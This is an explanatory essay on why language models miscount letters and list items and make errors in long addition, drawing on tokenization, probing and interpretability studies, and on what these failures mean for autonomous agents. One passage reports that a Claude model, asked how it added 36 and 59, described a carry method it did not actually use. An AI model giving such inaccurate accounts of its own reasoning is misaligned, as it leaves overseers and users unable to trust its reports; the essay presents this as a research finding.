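# Why language models fail at elementary logic and arithmetic, and what the failures say about autonomous agents

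## How a language model answers a question, and what an agent adds

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these programs on huge amounts of text and offer them to the public in products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer questions, write software and help with mathematics. These programs sometimes get a sum wrong, miscount the letters in a word or miss an inference that almost any reader would draw. Explaining these errors requires understanding how the programs work. People disagree more about whether the errors also show that dependable *agents* (language models that carry out tasks on their own) are far off.

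Language models' failures at elementary logic and arithmetic look very odd beside the mathematics they helped produce in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only barely faster than $n$ itself. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many $n$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. Outside mathematicians checked the argument. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found while working with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement from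 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In February 2026, the Google study *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues) reported that frontier models became markedly less accurate at adding two whole numbers as the numbers grew longer.

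These findings conflict a little less directly than they seem to. The addition study used models from 2024 and 2025 and told them to write just the answer. The mathematical results came from later models that could reason at length, in Alpöge's case over months of work with a person. Someone checked both mathematical results before anyone relied on them. How much these differences matter depends on what happens between a question and its answer.

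### From the question to the next token

Before a language model processes the question "What is 47 + 38?", a small program cuts the text into *tokens*, chunks that the model reads and writes as single units. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits, and each one has an entry in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Companies split numbers differently. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 47 is one token, while 4738 becomes 473 and 8. Google's Gemini 2.5 models appear to take digits one at a time, according to evidence that Bie and colleagues collected, so 47 becomes 4 and 7. A vocabulary entry doesn't encode a number's size, so a model has to learn that 47 is one less than 48 from how these tokens are used in text.

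The network is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises all the lists in stages called *layers*. A modern model has scores of layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. Each layer has two steps. The first, *attention*, moves information between positions in the text. For position $t$, the layer computes a weight $w_{t,i}$ for every position $i$ up to and including $t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and gives position $t$ the mixture $\sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i} v_i$, where $v_i$ is the information available from position $i$. (A real layer computes many such mixtures in parallel.) The second step is a further calculation on each position separately. At the end of the question, attention can therefore combine information from the lists for 47, the plus sign and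 38, and the second step can work on the result. The position that holds 47 cannot use information from 38, because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the computation has worked, most of the probability is on 85, or on 8 in a model that writes single digits. The surrounding software then picks a token. It may take the most probable one or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random drawing is one reason a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

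Each run from input to next token is called a *forward pass*. The number of layers is fixed, so the model uses the same number for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

To write more than one token, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The answer therefore comes out from left to right, whereas a person adding on paper starts at the right. The person adds 7 + 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8. A model that writes one digit at a time and answers immediately has to produce the 8 first, so it must work out the carry within that one forward pass, before the 5 has been written. If it writes 7 instead, it cannot erase the mistake, and the next pass continues from text that includes the wrong digit. GPT-5 avoids this problem here because 85 is a single token, but the problem returns when a sum takes up several tokens.

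### What training rewards

Training sets the numbers that determine the attention weights and everything else in the calculation. In the first and largest stage, *pre-training*, the model receives a passage with the next token hidden and assigns probabilities to the possible tokens. A procedure then adjusts the network slightly so that the actual next token would have been more probable. Developers repeat this process, called *next-token training*, over billions or trillions of examples. A page containing "47 + 38 = 85" teaches the model some arithmetic. A page that misprints the sum pushes the model toward the error, because the procedure raises the probability of whatever came next without checking whether it is correct.

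*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that several researchers blame this objective for reasoning failures because it favors completing statistical patterns over working things out. Others point to attention, which can spread too thin on complicated tasks. These are proposed causes, and next-token training cannot fully explain the failures of current systems because it is no longer their only training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, developers now add *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check the answer and give the reward. For our sum, 85 would earn the reward and 75 would not, however many misprints the model had seen.

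### Four set-ups

The same trained model can answer "What is 47 + 38?" in four different ways, which people tend to conflate in public debates about what language models can do.

A language model can give an **immediate answer**. It writes the answer first, and all the computation happens in the forward passes that produce those few tokens.

A language model can also write out intermediate steps, called a **chain of thought**, before it answers: "7 + 8 is 15, so the last digit is 5 and I carry 1." When it writes the digit that depends on the carry, the carry is already in the text, where attention can use it. Writing the steps also gives the model many more forward passes before it answers. A user can ask for such steps in the prompt, but a *reasoning model* has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought first. The safety report illustrates the gain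 with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. Without reasoning, a model proposed a sugar cube and explained how each line fitted. A reasoning model used the extra text to compare a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and settled on coffee. One riddle is little evidence of how often reasoning helps.

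With **tool use**, the model writes a request to an outside program, such as a line of Python that adds 47 and 38. Software runs the line and puts the result into the text, and the model copies it into its answer. Python handles the carry correctly, but the model can still make mistakes before or after the calculation. Bie and colleagues found that a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better than the models that couldn't, and that its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

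An **agent** is a language model in a loop. It chooses an action, observes the result, and chooses again until it reaches a goal or gives up. Hannah Moran of Anthropic described agents as "models using tools in a loop" in a workshop remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote down. Anthropic reports that some of its customers reserve the word for fully autonomous systems that run for extended periods, while others apply it to software that follows a predefined workflow. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes a workflow, whose path the programmer fixes in advance, from an agent, which adapts its path to the results it gets.

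Suppose the 47 and the 38 are the amounts on two receipts, and someone has asked an agent for the month's expenses. The agent has to find the folder, read the receipts, enter the amounts, add them up and perhaps compare the total with a bank statement. It could add correctly and still fail by overlooking a third receipt. It could also misread 38 as 33, notice that the total doesn't match the bank statement, and go back. A loop therefore gives the agent more chances to make errors, but also chances to correct them. Which effect is larger depends partly on the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permissions (the safety report calls it scaffolding).

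A good harness can produce a sound result from a large amount of fallible writing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of Claude agents that wrote about six billion tokens while translating the known proof of that theorem into Lean, which took a little under two weeks. Presumably a fair number of those tokens were mistakes, but Lean rejects false steps, so the mistakes slowed the work without making the proof unsound. Few offices have a comparable automatic check for their expenses.

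A failure in one set-up need not occur in the others. A model that gets a long sum wrong when it answers immediately may get it right with a chain of thought, and very likely will if it uses Python. An agent, in turn, can lose track of its task in ways that a model giving a single answer cannot. An early 2025 article in Quanta Magazine shows how easily public discussion loses sight of these differences. Near the start, it raises the possibility that it is time to consider other approaches to AI, and its evidence includes GPT-4's poor multiplication in 2023 and proofs about what transformers cannot compute. The article discusses chains of thought, which it treats as an extension of pattern matching, but never mentions a model that passes the multiplication to a calculator. That omission may be reasonable for readers who want to know what a transformer is, but it leaves out the set-up that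 matters to readers who want to know what an agent can do.

Even careful readers cannot always tell which set-up produced an answer. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with access to the web and other software, so a screenshot of a silly answer often doesn't show which model wrote it or whether it reasoned first. *AI-rithmetic* gives the prompt but no reasoning settings, so it is safer to say that its models were asked for just the answer than that they answered immediately. The following sections describe the set-up for each result, as far as the researchers reported it.

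### What counts as elementary, and what counts as far

An *elementary failure* is a wrong answer to a question that most adults without special training get right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same standard. Its tasks are ones that a majority of people can complete, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and even the best models tested did not pass every time. The standard excludes much of what Song and colleagues count as a reasoning failure, which is any response that departs markedly from logic, relevance or fact, however hard the question.

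Long addition fits the definition only when it is done on paper. Most adults can add two fifty-digit numbers that way, given patience, but hardly any can look at the numbers and read out the total from left to right. If a chain of thought serves the model as paper serves a person, then a wrong total after a chain of thought is an elementary failure. A wrong total in an immediate answer may still reveal a good deal about the network, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability most adults have, because most adults could not answer immediately either.

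An *autonomous agent* is an agent that a person can leave to finish tasks that are both long and varied without checking each step. In February the safety report listed independent multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Later that year the Fermat agents worked for almost two weeks, but their task was hardly varied, and Lean did the checking that a person would otherwise have had to do.

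People who say that such agents are near or far may be measuring different things. One is *missing abilities*, meaning parts of the work that no current system can do, however many attempts it gets. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises this possibility by describing hypothetical models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. An elementary failure would be good evidence of a missing ability if it occurred on every attempt, even when the model used a chain of thought and tools.

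Another is *insufficient reliability*, where the system can do each part of the work but does not do it every time. An occasional wrong sum is evidence of this. The harm depends on what happens to the bad attempts. A mathematician can throw away ninety-nine failed proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts, but a firm whose agent pays its invoices has to deal with the consequences of every payment.

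The last is *years*, which can't be estimated from a list of errors made on a given date alone, because a forecast also needs a rate of improvement. Two people who agree about every recorded failure can therefore still disagree about the date. A missing ability might arrive soon if developers find a way to train it, while even a small shortfall in reliability might take a long time to remove.

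## Counting letters, words and list items

In 2024, asking how many r's are in "strawberry" became a standard way to expose a language model's weaknesses. Most models answered 2, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). The correct answer is 3, which a child who can spell the word can work out. The usual explanation, that the model never receives the letters, is true but incomplete, because models also miscount things they do receive one by one.

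### From letters to tokens

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The network receives three vocabulary entries, and the entry for "berry" does not show its two r's. To count the r's correctly, the model has to recall from training that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, then add them. Common letter sequences tend to get their own tokens, so "measurement" is a single token for GPT-4o while "girlfriend" is two. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that other models cut "strawberry" differently.

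If the word is typed as "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter normally becomes a separate token, so the model can pick out the r's without recalling the spelling. Asking the model to list the letters first has much the same effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered 3 when *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* split the question this way. But this example covers only one word, and it can't show whether the model was helped by the separate letters or by the extra forward passes it used to write them out.

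Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, measured how common these errors were. They asked GPT-4o for the number of r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. They then fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case other words with their r counts. The error rate fell to 0.74%. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model had learned how many r's each token contains. But the same training also cut its errors on the letter m from 11.77% to 1.60%, although the examples contained no m counts. The model must already have known roughly where the m's were. (Its errors on the letter a barely changed, for reasons that remain unclear.)

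Fu and colleagues asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to count each letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but still made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. The models seldom reported a letter that wasn't in the word. Most of their errors were on repeated letters, which they usually undercounted. Fu and colleagues then looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. When the two copies are in different tokens, a model only has to recognize the letter in each token, which models can generally do, and add 1 and 1. The models failed about as often in this case as when both copies were in the same token, so the errors come from the adding as well as from the hidden spelling.

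### Lists of whole words

Lists of common words remove the spelling problem. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (September 2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists, each with 3 to 15 items in brackets, and told them to return just the number of items. The common words were everyday nouns such as "apple" and "window", and each noun in the paper's examples is one token. Other lists used rare words, foreign words or random strings such as "7nyh5", which take about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them.

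| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Typical wrong answer | Right count readable inside when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Too high | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | A nearby even number | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low | 96% |
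| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |

Every model did better on random strings than on common words, even though random strings split into more tokens. This rules out the simple idea that more tokens make a list harder to count. Tokenization could still cause some of the errors, because random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped the models.

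The models also made different kinds of errors. Qwen 2.5 32B counted all 20 lists of ten common words correctly, but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, where it usually answered 12. It got 75% right at twelve items and none at fifteen, where it tended to answer 14. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its count was nearly always too low. Models from the same developer don't reliably share these error patterns. The larger Gemma 2 model tended to answer with even numbers, but a smaller one didn't, and it gave one fixed number for most of the longer lists.

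### The count inside the network

The last column of the table comes from *probes*. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the network's internal numbers to see whether they can read some quantity off them. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted theirs at the position where the model is about to write its answer. On lists that a model had just miscounted, the probe recovered the right count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe fitted to shuffled counts.

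In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found something similar for letters. Their models had 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is small by current standards, and had to answer in one forward pass. The right answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the one in three expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1 whatever the word. Yet at the word's last token, probes could read the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words not used to fit them. Some of this information was gone by the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The final layers then shifted probability away from the right count and towards the model's habitual answer.

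*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), by the independent researcher Garcia, explains the gap geometrically. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final list of numbers with a stored list for that token. Garcia found that the direction in which the internal numbers change as the count rises is almost at right angles to the stored lists for the digits, so a higher count does little to raise the score of the right digit. Retraining a small part of the attention step raised one Qwen model's score on counting tasks from 7.2% to 83.1%. The starting figure depends heavily on the test setup, as the same model scored between 0.1% and 38.8% with other prompt formats and answer lengths. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes the gap to a failure to route the count to the output.

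A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so finding the right count with a probe does not show that the model uses it, as Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the network's internal numbers is a better test, and the results are mixed. In one late layer, Ait Hou and colleagues took the output of the second step, which processes each position separately, and multiplied it by −0.5. This repaired 20% to 25% of the errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen, it also fixed 84 answers while breaking 182 others. Pushing the internal numbers towards those typical of the right count repaired more errors in all three models, but it cut Gemma's accuracy on lists it had previously counted correctly from 100% to 35%. If the models had the correct count and only failed to output it, one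 would expect these changes to repair more errors and break fewer correct answers.

### Positions, totals and training

Researchers disagree about why the count goes wrong. One explanation is *position encoding*, the numbers developers add because attention alone ignores the order of the tokens. Standard encodings measure position in tokens, and Golovneva, Wang and colleagues argue in *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) that this is often the wrong unit. A model that has to count the uses of "Alice" in the last sentence can't tell from token positions alone where that sentence begins. GPT-4 answered 1 instead of 0 when the name appeared only in the sentence before.

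Golovneva and colleagues let the network learn what to count. For each earlier token $k$, it computes a gate $g_{ik}$ between 0 and 1, and the distance from token $i$ back to token $j$ becomes

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k=j}^{i} g_{ik}.$$

If the gate is 1 at full stops and 0 elsewhere, the distance is measured in sentences. In one experiment, small models were trained to give the final value of a variable after a sequence of commands that reset it, increased it by one or did nothing. With three variables, the error rate was 17.8% with ordinary relative positions and 1.2% with the learned ones. This supports the position explanation, but the sum $p_{ij}$ is itself a running total, so the result fits equally well with the idea that ordinary transformers fail because they lack a running total.

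Attention also makes counting hard because it averages. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ tokens in a text are r's and attention weighs all tokens equally. The output then contains the share $k/n$. Repeating the text doubles the count but leaves the share unchanged. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) uses this argument to show that a transformer layer without position information can't count in texts of varying length. Simply marking the last position removes this obstacle, because it lets the network take the length into account. *Contextual Counting* (2024) proves that a small transformer can do a related counting task without any position encoding if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

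On long inputs, averaging is limited by numerical precision. In a string of $n$ ones followed by a zero, the share of ones is $n/(n+1)$. At $n = 100$, adding another one changes this share by about 0.0001, but bfloat16, a number format common in language models, stores values just below 1 in steps of about 0.004. A real network has many other numbers to work with, but in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that under certain assumptions it cannot distinguish two long inputs that differ by one repeated token. They also found that Google's Gemini 1.5 quickly got worse at counting ones as the string grew, and that its most common answer by far was 100. Limited precision may well explain failures on strings of hundreds of tokens, but it can't easily explain why a model fails at eleven items and succeeds at twelve.

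The evidence suggests that models keep some kind of tally when they count. This argues against another explanation for their errors, that one forward pass has nowhere to keep a running total. A person counting a list updates a single number at each item, whereas a transformer sends every item through the same fixed number of layers. Yet in three of the six open-weight models that *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined, changing the internal signal for the count at the items' positions changed the answer, which suggests that those models build the count up along the list. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies a small part of the network that tracks a target length, and finds it in use across several tasks and models.

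However, the tally seems to have a limited range. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe on lists of up to ten items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its average prediction stayed at about ten for every length. If the internal signal had kept rising by the same amount with each item, the probe's predictions should have risen too.

The particular wrong numbers most plausibly come from training. Most letters occur in a word once or not at all, so a model that has learned to expect 1 will undercount repeated letters. Similarly, 100 is much more common in text than 103. Later training can strengthen these biases. Qwen 2.5 32B was 47 percentage points better on even lengths than on odd ones before instruction training, and 77 points better afterwards. Garcia adds that most digits in the training text have nothing to do with counting, so training does little to connect the model's internal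 count with the digits. However, nobody has traced a specific error to specific text. Fu and colleagues found almost no relation between a word's frequency and the errors on it. Ait Hou and colleagues found that how often each number appears in a sample of the OLMo model's training data did not predict the model's accuracy on lists of eight or more items.

### Which repairs work

The best-supported fix is to make the model write out the items before it gives the count. With that instruction, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B counted lists of 10 to 15 items correctly 98% to 100% of the time, and OLMo 2 32B did nearly as well. If a model numbers the items as it writes them, it only has to add one at each step to a number already in the text.

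Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will take those steps. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B writes a chain of thought before answering, yet it got only 45% of the common-word lists right and favored even numbers, as related Qwen models did. Ait Hou and colleagues didn't test this model with the instruction to list the items. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies as showing that explicit reasoning, rather than scale or fine-tuning, reliably makes models count letters correctly. Fine-tuning on r's worked very well for r's but left the errors on the letter a unchanged, which may be a reason not to rely on it.

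Running code avoids the spelling problem. The Python expression `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3, and to write it the model only has to copy the word's tokens. A long list is riskier because the model has to copy every item into the program. Barbero and colleagues make this point about tools in general, and their tests show that copying can fail. Given a string of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to misreport the last digit when the string was about 300 digits long.

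An agent also has to recognize that it needs to count. Ait Hou and colleagues told two models to state how many arguments (inputs) they would pass to a tool, using the same lists as before. Qwen 2.5 32B was 90 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones, about the same gap as with the plain question, and most of Gemma 2 27B's gap also remained. The models weren't running a real tool, but agents do have to count like this during other tasks, without being told to list the items first.

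Newer models answer the original strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots from November 2025 in which small variations on it still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and the prompt included a distracting remark in parentheses. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, which would make a correct answer to it a poor test of counting. The November failures came from a few attempts to trick the models, so they don't provide an error rate. Comparable measurements of letter and list counting for the leading models of late 2026 don't seem to have been published yet.

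## Addition and multiplication inside the model

A developer can train a model on the answer to the strawberry question, but not on the answer to every possible sum. Two random twenty-digit numbers have almost certainly never appeared together in any text, so a model that adds them correctly must have computed the total. Language models have long had trouble with such sums. Google's mathematics model Minerva got over 80% of 10-digit additions right but a little over 20% of 18-digit ones, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022).

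### Ten thousand sums

Bie and colleagues gave newer models a longer version of this test. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked each model to write only the total, which makes 10,000 sums per model. They graded generously, counting a reply as correct if it contained the right total anywhere, even if the model then gave a different final answer.

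At 20 digits, most models already made a noticeable share of errors. When they couldn't run code, their accuracy fell further but unevenly as the numbers grew, and some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones. We can't infer from these results how often newer models from late 2026 get a long sum wrong.

Most of the errors fit one of two patterns. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds as if one of the numbers were shifted a few places left or right. In a *close carry error*, it carries a one from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry one from a column that adds up to 10.

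| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Digits per token | Typical slide in misalignment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Less consistent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. The percentages are shares of each model's errors, so a model with a high share may still have made few errors. GPT-5 seems to have misaligned numbers far less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most common slide accounts for fewer than a hundred of GPT-5's answers and about two thousand of Gemini's. Some models also produced runaway answers, which had at least 50% more digits than the correct total and occasionally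 ran to thousands of digits.

### Lining up the digits

A person adding on paper writes one number under the other, with units below units. A model receives the numbers one after the other in a single line of tokens and has to work out which digits share a place value. If it adds 555,555 and 123,456 but shifts the first number one place to the left, it computes 5,555,550 + 123,456 and gets 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned when at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time, so these matches are very unlikely to be coincidences.

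Tokens of several digits can make the alignment harder. Here is how 1,234,567 + 89,012 looks when a tokenizer cuts the digits into threes, starting from either end:

| Cut | First number | Second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 890 · 12 | 132 · 357 · 9 |
| From the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 89 · 012 | 1 · 323 · 579 |

When the numbers are cut into tokens from the right, 234 and 89 are both thousands and add up to 323, and 567 and 012 add up to 579. Each token of the total is the sum of the tokens in the same position, plus any carry. When the numbers are cut from the left, 123 is in ten-thousands and 890 is in hundreds. No token in the first number covers the same decimal places as a token in the second, so the model has to regroup the digits before it can add.

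OpenAI's tokenizer splits numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) reversed this by writing the numbers with commas. The tokenizer makes each comma a separate token, so the digits of 8,302,080 are grouped as 8, 302 and 080. They gave models from March 2023 eight solved examples followed by a sum of two numbers with seven to nine digits. The commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

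Commas seem to have helped because of how they grouped the digits. Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations. One was that commas are the usual way to write large numbers, but dollar signs and hash marks in the same places worked about as well, even though hardly anyone writes numbers like that. The other was that extra tokens give the model extra forward passes, but separators that grouped the digits from the left added just as many tokens and didn't help.

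GPT-3.5's errors followed a regular pattern. When the total had as many digits as the longer number, the model did about equally well whether the digits were split into tokens from the left or the right. When the total was a digit longer than both numbers, its accuracy with the split from the left fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, it wrote the first three digits correctly and got the fourth wrong, which is where the answer's second token begins. Singh and Strouse think this pattern suggests a systematic but flawed procedure, since loose matching to similar sums in the training text would presumably produce more scattered errors. GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself by rewriting the problem with separators before answering, and it was then almost as accurate as when the user supplied them.

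Bie and colleagues' results show that uneven tokens are only part of the explanation. They always used two numbers of the same length, so the tokens of one matched the tokens of the other. GPT-5 still misaligned them, though less often when the length was a multiple of three and every token was full. Models that read one digit at a time have no uneven tokens, yet they made more misalignment errors overall. Most models typically misaligned the numbers by exactly one full token, which is three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one digit for Gemini and Gemma. The models seem to fail to find the right place in a long row of similar tokens, which would make these errors related to the counting errors in the previous section.

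### Close carries

A misalignment usually spoils the whole total, whereas a carry error may change just one digit. Most carries are easy to predict. A column containing 8 and 9 always carries a one, and a column containing 2 and 3 never does. The difficult case is a column whose digits add up to 9, because it carries a one only if it receives one from the right.

Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models work out each digit of a sum by looking only one column ahead. In 147 + 291, the first digit of the total depends on whether the tens column carries. It does, since 4 + 9 is 13, so the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to only 9, so a model that looks one column ahead finds no carry and wrongly writes 3. The units add up to 12 and carry a one into the tens column, which becomes 10, so the right total is 402.

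Small transformers trained only on arithmetic showed a similar weakness. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all the failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, including two in a row, and the wrong digits were mostly the first or second of the total. Singh and Strouse, however, found no relation between the number of carries in a sum and GPT-3.5's accuracy. Both results can hold if only carries that are close together cause errors. GPT-3.5 also reads three digits at a time, so the carries that mainly matter are those between tokens. Singh and Strouse found that, apart from errors on the fourth digit, nearly all of its errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, which is where such a carry is added.

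When two random numbers are added, about 19% of the columns have close carries, which is about 19 in a 100-digit sum. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so 19 are close. If a one is carried in from the right, the close pairs are those that add up to 8 or 9, and there are also 19 of these.

Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each one wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. If it makes no other kind of error, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability

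$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 19$, this is $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$. A model that handles 99 out of 100 close carries correctly would still get about one in six 100-digit sums wrong. If $p$ were 0.1%, it would get 98% of them right. (Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, applied the same formula to their output in general in 2023.)

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries. They fitted $p$ to each model's overall error rate, which does not determine where in the sum the first error occurs. If the errors are independent, a model should get exactly $i$ close carries right before its first error with probability $p(1-p)^i$. The observed errors followed this curve closely for Gemma 3 27B and roughly for most of the other models. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, the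 one nearest the units. This fits limited lookahead, since few columns are left at that point to produce an unexpected carry.

Independent errors at a fixed rate suggest that the model carries correctly most of the time but has no procedure that works every time. If it had the wrong rule for carrying, it would fail almost every time the rule applied. In the first section's terms, the problem is reliability more than a missing ability.

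### How a network adds two short numbers

Researchers have also studied what happens inside a network during addition, mostly using numbers short enough for the model to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

In a 2025 study in Anthropic's online series Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They broke the network's activity down into *features*, patterns that respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number that ends in 9. They found two parallel paths. One combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get a total near 92. The other handles only last digits, and in it a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

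This method needs no explicit carry, because the rough path determines the tens digit if its estimate is off by less than 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn that method at school, but the researchers found a different one in the network. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it actually calculates.

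The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to add the volume number to the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9, and so predicts a publication year that ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

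Why would a network split up a sum like this? Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an answer based on how it stores numbers. They examined three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the internal representation of a number $a$ is close to a fixed mixture of the quantities

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

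The first quantity places the number on a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, and adding $T$ to the number brings it back to the same point, like the hand of a clock with $T$ hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix, because a line combined with a circle makes one.

On a circle, addition becomes rotation. For 47 + 38, the number 47 is seven tenths of the way round the circle with $T = 10$, and 38 is eight tenths of the way round. Their sum is one full turn plus five tenths. The full turn doesn't change the position, so the last digit is 5 and no carry is necessary. On the circle with $T = 100$, the two numbers add up to 85 hundredths of a turn. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with $T = 10$, so a little noise makes 84, 85 and 86 hard to tell apart. A circle with a large $T$ for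 the rough size and circles with a small $T$ for the exact digit would do much the same job as the two paths in Claude.

Experiments that replace parts of the computation provide evidence that the networks use the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal values for that number at a chosen layer with those for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and inserting a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that summary on three other tasks (dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$), so the networks probably store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

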